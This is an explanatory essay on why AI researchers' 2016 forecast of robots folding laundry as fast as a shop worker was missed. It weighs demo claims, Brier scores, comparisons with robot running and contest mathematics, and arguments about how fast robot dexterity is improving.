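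News coverage can overstate what a robot demonstration shows. In August 2025, the robotics company Figure released a video of its humanoid picking up, smoothing, folding and stacking towels. Ngo (2025) reported it under the headline *US humanoid robot folds laundry with human-like precision for first time*. Such a video can show that the robot is able to fold a towel neatly, but not how often it succeeds.

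A hidden operator is harder to spot, because a robot looks much the same whether software or a person is moving its arms. Coacci (2025) reported in Fortune that the humanoid Neo, from 1X Technologies, went on pre-order in 2025 for $20,000. DeGeurin notes that Neo does laundry and other chores while a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it. This arrangement is public knowledge, but when a company does not disclose one, a viewer could mistake the operator's skill for the robot's.

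Al Bayan's *روبوت ينجز مهمة الغسيل في الفنادق بـ 18 ثانية* (2026) describes a Chinese system that carries out the whole laundry cycle, and its headline is about a robot that completes hotel laundry in 18 seconds. Washing alone takes far longer than that, so the 18 seconds must refer to a smaller step, but it is unclear which one. The figure would be remarkable if the step were folding a shirt from a heap, but not if it were moving a basket.

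Sunday has proposed a reporting standard to make such claims comparable. A company may call a task a "Solve" only if it states three things:

- **Performance:** the success rate, quality and speed.
- **Scope:** the range of objects, places and starting positions that the results cover.
- **Adaptation cost:** any extra data, training, human intervention or changes to the system that each new site requires.

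Sunday says that it declared the scope and adaptation cost of its test, and fixed the grading rules, before the test began. One trained annotator graded each attempt and another reviewed the grade. Sunday also posted the evaluation videos. These rules would expose most of the tricks above, since a company would have to report its failures, its real folding times and any remote help. But a company can still choose a convenient scope (Sunday left out socks and underwear), grade its own attempts, and call a task solved at any speed, as long as it states the speed.

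### Does any robot meet the standard in December 2026?

No robot with published results meets every part of the forecast. Memo comes closest on clothes. It handles a wide variety of garments, starts from a heap and rarely fails. But it would have to be more than four times as fast to match the library visitors, and a practised shop worker is probably faster than they were.

It is also uncertain whether Memo folds as neatly as a shop worker. Its folds averaged 4.72 stars out of 5, and Sunday judged them similar to a person's in a few side-by-side examples. However, a fold could still get five stars with edges up to two inches (5 cm) out of line, which would be easy to see on a shop shelf.

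Gobano's robot is much closer to human speed, but it would still need to fold almost 50% more towels per hour to match it. Sewts's system already loads towels fast enough when a folding machine does the rest. Neither result covers shirts, trousers or sweaters, so on the published evidence, a clothing store employee still folds clothes faster than any robot that has to pick them out of a heap.

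## What the missed date shows about the experts and about robotics

The simplest conclusion from the missed date, that robotics progresses slowly, depends on four assumptions, each open to doubt: that folding was not feasible in 2022, that missing a 50% date counts as an error, that the respondents knew enough for their expectations to matter, and that laundry is typical of robotics.

### Was folding feasible in 2022?

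The survey asked when folding would be feasible, so a lab might have been able to build the machine in 2022 but chosen to work on something else.

In February 2023, Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities checked all 32 of the 2016 forecasts and judged the laundry milestone unmet. He needed a test that an outsider could apply. Because a feasible task takes less than a year to carry out, he counted a task as feasible on a given date if an AI system had publicly achieved it within a year of that date. About six and a half years had passed since the survey, so allowing for that extra year, he could judge forecasts up to 5.5 years ahead, which just included the median answer for laundry. Levermore acknowledged that his test was conservative, because it misses tasks that nobody attempted and results that labs kept private.

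He also made a rough guess about four tasks that labs had neglected: laundry, Angry Birds, beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, and beating the best Go players after no more practice games than those players had played. He gave a 40–50% chance that top labs would have achieved two of the four if they had tried a year earlier. He had spent less than 15 minutes on the estimate and gave it little weight. It is also weak evidence about laundry, the only one of the four tasks that needs a robot.

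Better evidence has appeared since 2024, because companies have now tried to make robots fold laundry. Investors are putting billions of dollars into humanoid robots, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), and several well-funded companies have made folding clothes one of their main tests. Their AI models are much better than anything a lab had in 2022. Yet π0 earned a little over half the available points in 2024, and Memo's median fold in July 2026 took more than two minutes. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* reports that an improved model from Dyna folds shirts of different fabrics and sizes at about 40 an hour, or 90 seconds each. If matching a shop worker had been less than a year's work at the start of 2022, one of these companies would probably have done it by now.

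However, none of them set out to meet this milestone. They want robots that can do many jobs, and Epoch AI argues that speed is not the main obstacle to selling them. A household robot could take five times as long as a person and still be useful if its owner is out. The survey allowed any kind of machine, so a lab that cared only about the milestone might have paired a robot that opens out clothes with a folding machine like FoldiMate's, much as Sewts does for linen.

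That design would still have needed a robot to pick up and open out each garment quickly, which was the slowest part of the job in 2022. Folding as fast as a shop worker was therefore probably not feasible at the median date. Its feasibility in late 2026 is less certain, because robots are far more reliable and their developers have had little commercial reason to pursue that speed.

### How serious is one miss?

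Even if robots could not fold laundry that fast by the forecast date, the forecast was not necessarily bad. When forecasters give accurate probabilities, half of the events they give a 50% chance of happening by a certain date will not have happened by then. One miss is therefore almost no evidence about the experts' accuracy, and judging it requires looking at the other 31 tasks as well.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander graded the 2016 median dates and found six too early and six too late, about what one would expect from forecasters with no general bias towards optimism or pessimism.

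Levermore used the Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate probabilities turn out to be:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The experts' answers implied that about nine of the 32 tasks would have happened. Levermore judged that 10 had, and gave the experts a score of 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to come 1.5 times sooner.

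Laundry made very little difference to this result. Levermore scored it as a 50% forecast, so it added 0.25 to a total of about 6.8 across the 32 tasks, or less than 4%. Six software tasks, including transcribing speech and writing simple Python code, account for about 70% of the total, because AI achieved them even though he scored each as having only a 10% chance. He had rounded each probability down to the nearest one respondents gave, which exaggerates these errors somewhat, but the experts' largest mistakes were still about software that arrived early.

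A score of 0.21 is not very impressive, though. A forecaster who gave every task the same 31% chance would have scored about the same, although choosing that number would have required knowing in advance that 10 of the 32 tasks would happen. The experts were about right on the overall pace, but the score gives little sign that they could tell which tasks would come first.

The forecast looks worse at ten years. If the milestone was unmet in mid-2026, the fixed-probabilities group's median answer of 90% scores 0.81 (0.9²), and the fixed-years group's median answer of 55% scores 0.30 (0.55²). Both are worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The published forecast, which averages everyone's curves, gave a chance between 50% and 75% by then, so it scores between 0.25 and 0.56.

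Accurate forecasters miss one in ten of the dates they are 90% confident in, so missing on a single task, even one given a probability of 0.81, does not prove overconfidence. The result is also not final under Levermore's test, because if someone demonstrates a robot that meets the standard before mid-2027, folding will count as having been feasible in mid-2026.

### Did the respondents know about folding?

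The laundry forecast came from about 30 people who worked on machine learning, and there is no reason to think many of them had tried to make a robot handle cloth.

Grace and colleagues offer some reassurance about this by comparing their results with a 2017 survey by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, in which he asked almost the same question about when machines would match people in general. The median date for a 50% chance was 2065 among Walsh's roboticists, 2061 among his AI experts and 2057 among the machine learning researchers. But a roboticist's advantage in forecasting laundry folding would come from experience with grippers and fabric, which a question about human-level AI does not test.

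On that general question, neither seniority nor citation count predicted a respondent's answer, but the region where they took their first degree did. The combined forecast was 30 years for respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Differences in technical knowledge seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Alexander uses the 2022 survey to make a stronger case for doubt. The median date for laundry moved back 5.5 years in the six years between surveys, from mid-2021 to 2027. His table misstates the standard as folding "as well as the best humans", which makes the task sound harder than it was, since the survey asked about the median shop employee. He suggests that people who have never thought a question through choose a number that sounds reasonable, and would choose the same one whenever they were asked: about three years for something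 easy, five to ten for something of medium difficulty, and fifty for something hard.

A date can also move for good reasons. If an event has not happened by someone's 50% date and they have learned nothing else, they should move that date to their old 75% date. For a person whose answers matched the medians of the fixed-probabilities group in 2016, the new date would be about two years later, in 2024. For the average of all 30 curves, it would be late 2030, because that average includes people who had always expected a long wait. The 2022 respondents' answer of 2027 falls between these dates, so the laundry dates alone cannot show whether people were updating their views or repeating a familiar number.

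Other tasks in the 2022 survey support Alexander better. Respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had reached that level in 2019. They expected five other tasks to take between four and ten years, but Alexander's judges ruled that ChatGPT achieved all five about three months after the survey. The correlation between the tasks respondents expected soonest and those AI achieved was only 0.1 to 0.2.

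Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016, so this is indirect evidence about the original 30. But most of these mistakes concerned software, the respondents' own field. The 2016 respondents are unlikely to have known more about handling cloth than about software, so the missed date is weak evidence that robotics has been slow.

### Is laundry typical?

The 2016 survey's other tasks give very different impressions of progress.

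| Task | Median wait in 2016 | Median date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 5.6 years | Early 2022 | Not met |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 years | Autumn 2024 | Not met |
| Win a 5 km street race on two legs | 11.8 years | Early 2028 | Robots are fast enough |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 33.8 years | Early 2050 | Met |

In April 2026, a humanoid robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, navigating by itself. The human record is about 57 minutes, according to the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026). The previous year's winner took 2 hours 40 minutes. Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner* (2026) describes a course with more than ten types of terrain, including slopes, curves and narrow sections.

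At its average pace, Honor's robot would cover five kilometres in 11 minutes 57 seconds. The fastest person over that distance on the road took 12 minutes 49 seconds. The robots had their own race alongside the human one, so this was not exactly the contest the survey described, but a robot fast enough to win that contest existed almost two years before the median date. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) also reports a 100m time of 9.39 seconds in August.

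Progress on LEGO has been more like progress on laundry. *Prompt-to-Product* (2025) describes two general-purpose robot arms that build brick structures from a user's written request. The arms have customised tools, which might break the survey's rule against specialised hardware, and they use only eight types of brick. In Generalist AI's *The Robots Build Now, Too*, a robot watches a person build a small structure and copies it, which requires sub-millimetre precision. Neither system builds arbitrary boxed sets from their instructions, and no other robot appears to do so.

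The Putnam is a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates that challenges even the best of them. In November 2025, DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems. The best human entrant had scored 90. AI therefore reached this milestone about 24 years before the respondents' median date. They had expected the laundry milestone 28 years before the Putnam one, but it remained unmet.

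Moravec's paradox describes this pattern. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or board games than to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. The usual explanation is that animals evolved to perceive and handle things over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort and do not notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and people find it hard, but it may need less computation. The 2016 respondents seem to have judged difficulty by how hard the tasks are for people, since they expected machines to fold laundry long before they could do contest mathematics.

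The paradox does not explain the race, because running is also an ancient skill. The respondents expected running to take longer than laundry or LEGO, but robots mastered it first. Epoch AI's explanation of why robots navigate better than they handle objects probably applies here too. Small errors in position rarely matter when a robot crosses open ground, and navigation skills learned in simulation transfer more reliably to the real world. The Conversation adds that a runner has a clear task and a predictable track, unlike a robot facing a heap of laundry.

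Laundry is therefore a poor guide to robotics as a whole. It is more informative about dexterity, the skilled use of hands.

### Is dexterity improving slowly or quickly?

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks progress will remain slow. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he points out that researchers have worked on robot hands for more than 65 years, and that the most common design is still a pair of parallel fingers, which dates from the mid-1960s. Nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over people's manual jobs within decades.

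Many companies hope to solve the problem by training neural networks on videos of people working or on recordings of remote-controlled robots. Similar training transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language software. Brooks replies that in those fields engineers first prepared the data to suit human perception. Speech software, for example, relies on signal processing from the telephone industry, which had worked out what a listener needs to hear. The videos and recordings that companies use to train robot hands contain little or no information about force and touch. Brooks has a commercial interest here, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid companies for investment, but this does not affect the point about missing data.

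His argument applies less to folding than to most other manual work. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who explains that towels and T-shirts suit current methods unusually well. Folding them takes little force, a simple pinching grip is enough, a camera can show whether the grip has worked, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. If Holson is right, a robot that folds T-shirts well may still be far from general dexterity.

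Holson has also supplied some of the best evidence that progress is now fast. In September 2025, he published 15 challenges for humanoid robots, such as opening a door with a key and spreading peanut butter. He expected the hardest to take a year to 18 months. A robot from Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Holson had assumed that some of the tasks would require force sensors, but the robot had none and judged force by using cameras near its fingers to see how things bent and squashed. He had thought that home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. Holson, a working roboticist, was too pessimistic in 2025 about a wider set of manual tasks than the laundry folding that machine learning researchers had been too optimistic about in 2016.

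However, Epoch AI puts the robot's average success rate on Holson's challenges at about 52%. It took about five times as long as a person to use a key, and about twenty times as long to fold a T-shirt that started inside out. Holson warns that such a robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards working in new conditions seems to need about ten times as much data.

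One robot has now coped with new conditions, at least in folding laundry. In autumn 2026, Memo folded 1,860 garments in 20 homes that were new to it, operating without remote control for 99.8% of the working time (周, 2026, *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*). Sunday did not retrain the robot for each home. Robots reached this point only about four years after SpeedFolding, although they have become little faster.
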